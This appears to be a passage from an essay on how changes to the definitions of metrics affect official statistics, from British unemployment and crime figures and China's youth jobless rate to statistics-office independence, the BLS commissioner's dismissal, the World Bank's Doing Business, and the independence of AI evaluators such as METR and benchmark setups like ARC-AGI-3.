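The dispute over stricter enforcement is harder to settle. In 1986 the government introduced the Restart programme for unemployed people and new tests of whether claimants were available for work. The Unit estimated that these removed 200,000 to 300,000 people from the count. A table from Radical Statistics, a group critical of the official figures, gives the effect of the tighter availability test as 95,000 people after one year and 120,000 after two. Officials made no allowance for these changes, arguing that the entitlement rules were the same and that the tests would not affect anyone who was available for work. That assumes everyone who stopped claiming had either found something to do or never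 been available, but some people probably gave up claiming while still looking for a job. The Unit's estimate, on the other hand, may include people who left the count because they found work.

Officials also applied their distinction when it worked against the government. In April 1995, a stricter medical test for sickness benefit was likely to send some people to the unemployment offices instead, which would raise the count. The statisticians decided that this was not a break in the series either, because these people would now have to look for work.

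### Recalculating the past but not the present

Whenever a significant change took effect, statisticians recalculated the national series back to 1971 and the regional ones back to 1974. Readers could therefore compare the adjusted national figures for 1979 and 1995 under the 1995 rules. The figures for smaller areas, such as parliamentary constituencies, still had breaks.

MPs often asked how many people would currently count as unemployed under the 1979 rules. A minister replied in Hansard (1987) that no reliable estimate was possible, and Tim Holt, the head of the statistics office, wrote in Hansard (1996) that such a figure would involve "unwarranted speculation". This was technically fair, because statisticians don't know who would claim today under the old rules. People who can't claim leave no record. Statisticians can take a group out of the old count because they know who was in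 it.

The adjusted series was therefore good for trends. It was much less useful for finding how many jobless people the count no longer covered, because each recalculation also removed the same groups from earlier figures. The Unemployment Unit made its own estimate until about the end of 1993. By its last calculation, the claimant count was about a million lower than the old register would have been. Officials could defend each change individually, but the nine official effects add up to a large net reduction of 531,000. That total is only a rough guide, because each effect reflects conditions at the time of the change.

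### Testing whether the changes all point one way

Eight of the nine changes lowered the count. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, the probability of eight or more reductions would have been

$$\frac{\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{10}{512} \approx 2\%$$

Statisticians call this a sign test. It uses only the direction of each change, so it still works when the sizes are disputed. Where the sizes are known, statisticians should add them up too, because one large change can outweigh several small ones. The British changes removed 551,000 people and added 20,000.

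The test assumes that the changes were independent, but the 1981 and 1983 exclusions of older men were stages of the same policy. Counting them as one change leaves seven reductions out of eight and raises the probability to 3.5%.

A low probability suggests that the changes had a common cause, but it need not be a wish to make the figures look better. Administrative records tend to keep people who should have been removed, so corrections usually lower the count. The corrections of 1985, 1986 and 1994 account for 56,500 of the reduction. Most of the rest came from decisions about who had to sign on or could claim benefit. When a government measures unemployment by counting claimants, its efforts to reduce claims will also lower the unemployment figure, whether or not anyone intends that.

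Readers can apply the same test to a developer's changes to a safety benchmark. The list has to include changes that made the developer look worse, such as Anthropic's decision in 2026 to count partial help as harmful, and it should be drawn up before anyone works out which changes favoured the developer. Otherwise a critic can pick only the suspicious changes, just as a developer can pick only the flattering explanations. A short list proves little, because three changes will all favour the developer by chance one time in eight, and five will one time in 32. A lopsided list is a reason to ask for scores under both the oldest and the newest rules instead of debating only the latest change.

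### The move to a survey

McLennan wanted Britain to publish monthly figures from the Labour Force Survey, which covers people whether or not they claim benefits. The survey uses the definition of unemployment set by the International Labour Organisation (ILO), a UN agency. People are unemployed if they have no job, can start one within two weeks, and either have looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting to start a job they have found. Ministers cannot change that definition by changing the benefit rules, although new rules may still affect whether people look for work. An MP told the Commons that the Royal Statistical Society had also concluded that the public did not trust the government's figures (Hansard, 1995).

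The survey had used the ILO definition since 1984, but its results appeared only annually until 1991 and quarterly from 1992. From April 1998 the statistics office published them monthly, as three-month averages. In a letter printed in Hansard (1999), Holt called the survey figure the office's measure of unemployment and said the office "also published" the claimant count.

The survey had already cast doubt on the critics' figures too. In summer 1994 it showed 2.64 million unemployed, only 112,000 more than the claimant count. Many of the people who had dropped out of the count, such as men who thought of themselves as retired, would not have counted as unemployed under the ILO definition. Although the totals were close, the two measures covered partly different groups. The survey included jobseekers who could not or did not claim, while the claimant count included some low-paid part-time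 workers who were entitled to benefit.

Britain kept the claimant count as a secondary figure, and the count's coverage continued to change with the benefit system. When better data on a new benefit, Universal Credit, became available in 2016, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised the figures from April 2015 onwards and told users that this created a discontinuity.

### China's youth unemployment rate

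In June 2023, China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%. The National Bureau of Statistics suspended publication of the rate in August, when the July figure was due. It resumed in January 2024, reporting a rate of 14.9% for December under a new method that left out students, according to Newsday (2024).

The bureau's director, Kang Yi, said the new method monitored youth unemployment more accurately, NDTV reported. The state-run Global Times attributed the suspension to work on survey methods that would better reflect the country's employment situation. The change has some merit, because a student who wants a few hours' work a week is in a different position from a graduate with no income, and a government may reasonably want to count them separately. But the ILO definition makes no exception for students who are looking for work and free to start, so the new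 headline rate is harder to compare with other countries' rates.

The bureau could have published both rates. Economists told Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) that they needed past figures on the new basis to make sense of the December one. An expert quoted by Newsweek went further and said that removing students had caused the drop. That may be largely true, but the published figures can't settle it. The old rate was a weighted average:

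$$r_{\text{all}} = s \times r_{\text{students}} + (1-s) \times r_{\text{others}}$$

where $s$ is the share of students among young people who are working or looking for work. Suppose that the rate for non-students was already 14.9% in June, so that the new method explains the whole drop. If students made up a fifth of the young workforce, 47% of them would have had to be unemployed. If they made up a tenth, it would have been 79%. The bureau needed to publish only one more number, the June rate without students, to show how much of the drop came from the method.

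June and December rates would differ even under one definition, because graduates start looking for work in summer. The bureau has continued to publish the rate without students, which had risen to 18.8% by August 2024.

If the bureau had changed the method without suspending publication, readers would have seen the rate drop sharply from one month to the next. After half a year without figures, they could mistake the drop for an improvement in the economy. Goldin (2024) points out in *Youth unemployment in China* that the rate was still high under the new definition, at about three times China's overall unemployment rate of 5.1%. When a producer suspends a metric, readers should ask for the missing months' figures under the old rules, or at least for one month's figures under both the old and new rules.

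### New rules for counting crime

In England and Wales, two changes to the rules for police-recorded crime made the figures look worse. The figures cover offences that people report or officers discover, and that the police then record. In April 1998 the Home Office, the interior ministry, added offences it had previously left out, including common assault and drug possession. It also moved closer to counting one crime per victim. If a thief broke into seven cars in a car park, the police recorded one offence under the old rules and seven under the new ones.

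The government had announced the changes on 1 October 1997, six months ahead, according to Hansard (1998). It then published the first year's total under both sets of rules, as The Independent's *Recorded crimes rise by 500,000 in a year* reported:

| Year to March | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4,545,337 | not available |
| 1999 | 4,481,817 | 5,109,104 |

The headline total rose by 12%, but under the old rules crime had fallen by 1.4%. Readers could work out from the published figures that the new rules had added 14%.

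The Home Office estimated the crime total under the old rules from samples of data instead of counting every crime twice, according to its *Criminal statistics England and Wales 1999*. The samples gave a sound national figure but were too small to show what had happened to particular offences in each police force. A single year of overlap also missed part of the effect of the new rules. Recorded violence rose by 16% in the following year, and the Home Office thought that some of the rise was a delayed effect of police forces getting used to the new rules, though it could not rule out a real increase.

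The National Crime Recording Standard followed in April 2002. Police forces had differed in whether they recorded reported crimes, and the standard was meant to make them consistent and give more weight to the victim's account. A Home Office evaluation cited in Hansard (2003) found that the standard raised recorded crime for 2002–03 by about 10%. The two changes together would have increased recorded crime by about 25% ($1.14 \times 1.10 = 1.254$) even if the police had received the same reports.

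A minister told Parliament that, without the effects of both changes, recorded crime had stayed broadly level over the five years (Hansard, 2004). A survey of victims showed that crime had fallen by 25% since 1997. A politician could therefore say that crime was rising, level or falling over the period and cite an official source each time.

### How the victim survey served as a check

The survey, now the Crime Survey for England and Wales, asks people about crimes they have experienced, including ones they never reported. Its methods and main crime types have remained comparable since 1981. The number of crimes in the police figures depends on three things:

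$$\text{recorded crime} = \text{crimes committed} \times \text{share reported} \times \text{share of reports recorded}$$

The survey estimates how many crimes were committed and what share of them victims reported. Statisticians can compare those estimates with police records to work out how many of the reports the police wrote down.

The share of reported crimes that police record has varied widely. The Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015) cites ONS estimates that it was between 50% and 60% in the 1980s and 1990s, just over 90% in 2003/04 and around 70% in 2012/13. A drop from 90% to 70% lowers recorded crime by 22% even if victims experience and report the same amount of crime. Some of the fall in recorded crime after 2004 therefore came from police recording a smaller share of the crimes reported to them, this time without an announced rule change.

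Andrew Dilnot, the head of the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that regular audits of police records had stopped in 2007–08. In late 2013, serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures (Full Fact, *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark*, 2014). In January 2014 the Authority withdrew National Statistics status, its mark of quality, from the police recorded crime figures. ONS, which published the figures, did not know enough about the underlying data to vouch for it, and had to meet 16 requirements before the status could return (Pullinger, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, 2015).

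The police inspectorate, HMIC, then checked how all 43 forces had handled a sample of 6,880 reported crimes. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that the police were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

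HMIC's 19% is lower than the roughly 30% implied by the victim survey, though both point to a serious shortfall. Some difference is expected because the inspectors worked from reports they could find in police systems, while the survey relies on victims' memories of having reported something.

The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. Several forces did accept that pressure to meet targets had distorted recording in the past. HMIC mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Crimes are left out whether an officer doesn't know the rules or is protecting a target, so the cause makes little difference to someone reading the statistics.

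Police recorded crime more accurately once inspectors were checking their records. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) puts accuracy at 80.5% in 2014 and 92.4% in the 2021 to 2022 inspections. That improvement alone would raise recorded crime by about 15%, slightly more than the new rules of 1998 did. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, since a company that becomes more willing to report incidents will seem to have become more dangerous.

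Inspections have also led some forces to record doubtful cases for fear of failing the next one, and HMIC's successor believes that several record too many crimes. The rules have changed too. From 2017 the police had to record two crimes in some cases involving harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour, but the Home Office reversed this in 2023. In May 2024 the regulator said that recording had become more accurate, but it had still not restored the quality mark.

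The victim survey is the better guide to long-term trends in the crimes it covers. But it can't cover murder, because it relies on interviewing victims, and police figures give a better picture of rare, serious offences such as knife crime. The survey temporarily lost its own accreditation because of problems with response rates, and regained it in October 2024 after a review found that its data quality was again close to the level of March 2020 (Office for National Statistics, 2024).

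## Deciding who may change a metric

Before anyone works out how to change a metric, someone has to settle who may change it. The best candidate is a person who will not look better or worse because of the result. Police forces in England and Wales record the crimes by which ministers and the public judge them, but the inspectors who found unrecorded crimes in 2014 did not work for those forces, and no chief constable could stop the UK Statistics Authority from withdrawing its quality mark from the police figures. The statisticians at INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, were not independent of the government whose inflation they measured.

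Full separation is rarely possible, because governments pay for official statistics and AI developers own the models that outsiders want to test. Statistical laws therefore divide the powers. A minister may decide that the country needs an unemployment rate and how much to spend on it, while someone else decides how to calculate the rate and which day to publish it.

### What makes a statistics office independent

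*The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, from the UN Statistics Division, sets out the basic international standard in ten short principles. European statisticians adopted them in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under the second principle, statistical agencies choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations". Others require agencies to explain their sources and methods, and entitle them to comment when someone misuses a figure. None of the ten covers who appoints or dismisses the head of the agency or sets its budget, so a government can accept them all and still replace a chief statistician who publishes an unwelcome figure.

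The European code of practice covers most of what is missing. It requires national law to guarantee the statistics office's independence. The head of the office has sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. A Greek court misread this rule when it convicted Andreas Georgiou. Governments must choose the head for professional competence alone, and the law must list the grounds for dismissal, which cannot include reasons that compromise professional independence. The code also calls for adequate staff and money, but a government can dispute what is adequate.

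Whoever controls a metric's methods should also control its release date, because a delay can have the same effect as a redefinition. If Marco Lavagna, then head of INDEC, had held the final say over release dates, he could have published Argentina's new price index on 10 February 2026 even if the economy minister objected. Without protection from dismissal, he would probably have lost his job for doing so.

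Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 added a regulator, the UK Statistics Authority, whose board has a majority of outside members and answers to Parliament instead of a minister. The Authority runs the Office for National Statistics and also judges whether figures from any part of government deserve the official quality mark. Because it therefore assesses its own office's work, the Act keeps the official who leads the assessments out of the production of statistics. Since 2016 a separate arm of the Authority, the Office for Statistics Regulation, has made these judgements.

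The Act also lets a minister block some changes to the Retail Prices Index (RPI), an old measure of inflation that usually overstates price rises and lost its quality mark in 2013. Payments on some government bonds rise with the RPI. If the Bank of England finds that a fundamental change to the index would seriously harm the holders of certain bonds, the Authority needs the chancellor's consent to make it. In 2019 the Authority proposed bringing the RPI into line with a better index, but the chancellor refused to consent to any date before 2030, when the last of those bonds matures. Britain will therefore have published an index that its own statisticians consider flawed for about seventeen years after it lost the mark. The veto is meant to protect investors, who bought the bonds on the understanding that the index would stay much the same, because the government, as the borrower, would gain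 from a lower figure.

The White House budget office's 2024 rule covers sixteen US statistical agencies and units. Most are parts of larger departments, and the rule requires those departments to leave decisions about methods and releases to the statisticians. But a regulation cannot override a statute, and by statute the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves for four years "unless sooner removed".

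### A dismissal over ordinary revisions

BLS estimates employment from a monthly survey of employers. It publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied and revises it over the next two months as late answers arrive. These are revisions in the narrow sense, because the definition of a job stays the same. On 1 August 2025, BLS reported slow job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers rigged.

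The revision was large, but BLS had made larger ones. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, rank it 28th in size among 482 employment releases since 1985, so BLS had made revisions at least that large about once every seventeen months. They add that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence at BLS.

Trump cited two earlier revisions as proof that McEntarfer had inflated job growth to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. BLS announced the first, which lowered the estimates by 818,000 jobs, in August 2024, and the second, which lowered them by 112,000, on 1 November, four days before the vote. An official who wanted to help Harris would have held both back. McEntarfer would also have struggled to fake a figure, because career staff finish the monthly numbers before the commissioner sees them. William Beach, whom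 Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, made this point publicly within days of the firing.

Some of the protections worked. William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran BLS in the meantime, and it reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. The figures stayed honest because the people who calculated them kept their jobs and nobody changed their methods. However, the 2024 rule did not protect McEntarfer, and the administration had already disbanded the outside boards that advised BLS on collecting and analysing data.

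### What the dismissal may have cost

Bloom and colleagues, including Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, tried to measure the damage to trust. They used an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after an event and attributes the difference to the event. They chose the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks the share of newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week after, a rise of about 50%. They limited the window to seven days on each side to exclude swings caused by trade policy in July and by a controversy at the Federal Reserve later in August.

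The revisions were also a reason for worry on 1 August, and that afternoon Adriana Kugler announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board. The team estimated the effect of the revisions from how the index had moved after earlier revisions of different sizes, and removing it cut the rise from 126.8 points to 118.4. Of 253 Google News articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so the team attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the firing.

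To turn points into dollars, they used an older study by Baker, Bloom and Davis, in which a 90-point rise in the monthly index went with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They scaled that down to a rise of 22.0 points lasting one week, and applied it to US output of $31,098 billion a year:

$$\frac{22.0}{90} \times 0.011 \times \frac{12}{52} \times \$31{,}098\text{ billion} \approx \$19.3\text{ billion}$$

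The team inferred this fall in output from a count of newspaper articles, and a different assumption at any step would change the estimate. If the firing and Kugler's resignation together explain the whole rise, the same method gives $73 billion. If uncertainty stayed high for a month instead of a week, the baseline becomes $84 billion. But industrial production swings more than the economy as a whole, so applying its 1.1% fall to all output probably overstates the loss. The older study found that employment fell by only 0.35%. If total output fell by the same proportion, the loss would be about $6 billion.

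The index is also a doubtful measure of what businesses believed. The press writes many articles when a president fires a statistician on live news, whether or not any company cancels an investment. Some of the 47 articles may also have been about the weak jobs report, which BLS would have published anyway.

The claim that something unusual happened has better support. The week's jump in uncertainty was the fifth largest around any of the 482 releases, while the revision was only the 28th largest, so the bad job numbers are unlikely to account for all of the jump. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but the $20 billion figure is little more than a guess at its order of magnitude. The team compares that figure with the BLS budget of $704 million and concludes that trust in the statistics brings benefits of about $25 for every $1 spent. But Trump's decision removed the BLS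 commissioner without changing the agency's budget, so Congress cannot use the ratio to estimate what another dollar for BLS would achieve.

### A career economist takes over

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who joined BLS in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). A few hours before the vote, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

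Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce the change beforehand along with the supporting research. This is close to what the European code requires, but it is one commissioner's promise. The president removed the previous commissioner and can remove this one as easily.

Staffing and funding have fared worse. Mutikani writes that more than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025, BLS had reduced the sample behind its consumer price index and dropped about 350 indexes from its report on producer prices. A government shutdown that autumn left October without an unemployment rate for the first time in the agency's history. A government can damage a metric in these ways without changing its definition. Smaller samples make figures noisier, and where BLS later revises a figure, a noisier first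 estimate leads to the kind of large revision that Trump took for fraud.

The administration also plans to move about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a category with weaker job protection. Groshen fears it will include statisticians on the grounds that their numbers affect policy. If it does, a future president could remove the people who do the calculations, who protected the numbers in 2025, as well as the commissioner.

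### When the countries in a ranking own the producer

The World Bank's annual report *Doing Business* ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. BLS depends on a single government, but the Bank depended on nearly all the governments it judged in the report. Those governments owned the Bank and voted on its capital, and some also paid it for advice on reform.

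In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking. A draft of the next report put China 85th. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, found that senior managers first looked for a change of method that would help, such as adding Hong Kong's results to China's. The team then altered some of the data behind China's score, which moved China to 78th, the same as the year before. Including Hong Kong would have been a redefinition, which the Bank might even have defended in public. Within weeks, managers settled instead for falsifying the data to reach the same rank.

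Two years later, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020. It released WilmerHale's findings in September 2021 and closed *Doing Business* the same day. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and by then led the IMF, rejected the findings about her role in the Chinese case. The IMF's board reviewed the findings and kept her as head.

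The Bank's dependence on its members also made honest changes look suspicious. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because repeated method changes had pushed the country down the ranking while its laws stayed much the same. The fall had happened under a left-wing president, and Romer's remarks led many Chileans to suspect a political motive. An outside review found no evidence of one. A producer with no stake in Chile's rank would have found it easier to convince people that it had no such motive.

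The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines experts' answers with surveys of companies and no longer includes the single overall ranking that governments used to advertise. The Bank publishes the detailed data so that others can reproduce the scores, and a public manual describes how staff collect, check and approve the data. These rules make tampering easier to catch, but the motive remains because the Bank is still scoring its own shareholders.

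### Who produces AI metrics

A developer that reports on its own models is like a government that runs its statistics office without a statistics law. The developer knows the models best, but it also writes the tests, decides what counts as a failure, chooses the release date and can leave out bad results. Three other kinds of producer can take over some of these powers.

| Producer | Access to models and records | Funding | Power to publish | Power over definitions |
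|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Its own business | Complete, including the power to publish nothing | Complete |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer grants, or models anyone can use | Donations, grants or fees | Depends on its agreement with the developer | Over its own tests |
| Government institute | Mostly what developers grant voluntarily | Taxes | Depends on its agreements and on ministers | Over its own tests |
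| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxes or levies | Set by law | Can set definitions that bind companies |

Outside evaluators can more easily do without a developer's money than without its permission. The nonprofit METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it does use large amounts of free access to their models. But it still relies on developers for most of its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen past evaluations, twelve of which METR carried out in partnership with developers. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone could download and test.

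Government institutes have public money and staff with security clearances, which matters for tests on weapons. But most are closer to ministers than a statistics office is. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on security threats and crime. Elected ministers may reasonably choose what a public body studies, as Itzcovich argued about Argentina, but that choice determines which harms are measured. The institute also helps fund METR, so their opinions are not entirely independent.

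Only regulators can compel developers to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and impose fines. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the Commission can amend that threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Few AI metrics have such a clear rule about who may change them. But regulators have their own interests too. For example, NHTSA narrowed its crash reporting partly to save staff time.

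### Testing a company on its own terms

Some of METR's earlier agreements with developers required it to submit reports to the company for approval. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and gave up any right to approve the public report. But each company could still redact information about itself. Each could also leave the pilot without METR disclosing that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

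METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the evaluators' need for good relations with the companies affected their work. They contested few redactions, and mentioned a redaction in the report only if they thought it highly relevant to their conclusions. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central, and they avoided inviting comparisons between companies. They stand by their conclusions. The pressure they describe is similar to what the World Bank's staff faced. METR deserves credit for describing it, but readers still have to trust its judgement about what was central.

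The terms improved later that year. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says that evaluators should own no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. It also says that Anthropic cannot publish everything itself because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

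METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

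Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. The assessment opens with such a disclosure. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

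Because of the notice, readers know that the estimate is partly an expert opinion based on material nobody else can check. Otherwise the published evidence would look like the whole case, and a critic who found it thin would conclude that METR had overreached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. He thinks the report was worth having despite the redactions, and he wants Congress to demand the full version.

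Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models are valuable to its rivals. But a commercially sensitive fact can also be embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a redaction. Statistics offices must also keep individual answers confidential, which they do by publishing totals, but the companies answering a price survey don't decide which lines the office must delete. It would be fairer for someone other than Anthropic to rule on disputed redactions, perhaps a regulator with access to the full text. When METR reviewed an earlier risk report, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

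METR also depended on Anthropic for a definition. Much of the evidence that it could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of capability. On that index, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for why the all-developer figure is lower, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An evaluator who can't choose the metric can still publish, as METR did, how much the result depends on choices that someone else made.

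Formal independence also matters less than whether an evaluator uses it. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, even though the company controls METR's access. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold. Still, Anthropic could stop inviting METR, much as Trump could fire McEntarfer, and no law would require the company to give a reason.

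METR has leanings too, since it exists to warn of catastrophic risks from AI and many of its donors share that worry. This could lead it to find acceleration where a neutral observer would not, though the evidence that it did so here is weak. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up before it looked. The better safeguard is to have several evaluators with different backers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but few organisations currently have enough access to repeat METR's analysis.

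*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection to treating evaluators as auditors. It argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that someone could check, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. An auditor of the Greek deficit could use the EU's accounting rules to show that a railway had been misclassified, but nobody has written equivalent rules for AI risk. An evaluator who declares that a company has passed is therefore relying on private judgement, and other researchers cannot improve on that judgement unless they see the evidence.

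This is a good argument for publishing more, but it does not make independence less useful. Vague rules give whoever interprets them more freedom to choose a convenient reading, so the choice of interpreter matters more.

### Dividing the powers over an AI metric

People with a stake in a metric can safely propose changes to it, and they know its faults best. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, was useful even though OpenAI competes on such tests. The person who approves a change should gain nothing from the new figure and should decide before seeing how it affects the newest model's score. In a small company, the approver may have to be a colleague outside the team launching the model, who is only weakly independent but still a better choice than the launch team.

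Anyone who would lose from a change should be able to object, as holders of British bonds can through the Bank of England. Objectors need enough access to calculate the metric under both definitions; otherwise, the objection is only a suspicion. They also need to be able to publish without the producer's permission, a right the UN principles give statisticians when a politician misuses their figures. Objectors don't need a veto, which would let the most cautious party keep a broken test in use for years, as the chancellor's veto has done with the RPI.

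The following division would suit the main kinds of AI metric:

| Metric | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who can object | Who publishes the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test in a system card | Anyone who runs or studies the test | A named methods lead with no part in launching the model | Outside evaluators with access to the old and new tests | The evaluator, without the company's approval; the system card links to it |
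| Public benchmark | Its maintainers, or any user who finds a fault | Maintainers with no stake in the models they rank | Developers of those models, and independent researchers | The maintainers, next to the scores |
| Capability threshold | The developer's safety staff | The developer's board, after an outside review | The reviewers, employees and regulators | The objector; the developer prints a reply in the policy |
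| Incident count | The regulator, or companies that must report | The regulator, after a public consultation | Reporting companies, researchers and people harmed | The regulator, with its reply |

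## Recording versions and announcing changes

People need an exact description of a safety test before they can approve or object to a change in it. Producers often lack such a description, because part of the definition exists only in the code that runs the test or in the habits of the people who run it. They should write the definition down before anyone proposes to change it.

### What the record contains

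A definition record needs seven entries. The table shows them for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal.

| Entry | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Concept | How efficiently a model learns to act in an unfamiliar environment |
| Test items | 55 unpublished games; another 25 are public |
| Scoring rule | The model's number of actions, compared with the median for people who completed the same level |
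| Grader | Software that registers when a player completes a level |
| Test setup | What the model can remember between moves, the wording of the prompt, and any spending limit |
| Model version | Name and release, plus the "reasoning effort", a setting for how long the model thinks |
| Refusals and failed runs | Tasks for which a model produces no output count as incorrect |

A change to any entry can change the score. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test but 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Someone who cites "the ARC-AGI-3 score" without naming the set of games could mean either result.

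The grader matters more when answers are open-ended and another AI model marks them. OpenAI uses a grading model that searches the web to measure how often its models get facts wrong. If it switched to a grader that caught more errors, the measured error rate would rise even if the answers stayed the same. In May 2026, OpenAI was still using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to grade its test of gender stereotypes. Keeping an old grader keeps the scores comparable, though it may miss things.

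Producers easily forget to record how they treat refusals. Suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of dangerous laboratory work with 100 questions. The model refuses 20, answers 48 correctly and gets 32 wrong. It scores 48% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the developer leaves them out. On one test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI uses, experts score 54%, so with results like these the treatment of refusals would decide whether the model appeared to know more than the experts. Counting refusals as wrong is especially risky in a test of dangerous knowledge, because a model that has learned to refuse more often will seem to know less.

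Rules for failed runs can also interact with other rules. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize planned a firm spending limit for each game after Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to test. If unfinished tasks count as incorrect, an expensive model fails every level it doesn't reach before hitting the limit. That may be reasonable in a test of efficiency, but readers need to know both rules to interpret a low score.

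### Why one model scored both 70.3% and 100%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's "Standard" setup and 100% in the "Provider Adapter" setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter setup uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

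ARC Prize began reporting the second kind of score after a complaint from OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on its own memory features, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and promised to publish and label both results from then on, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

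| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
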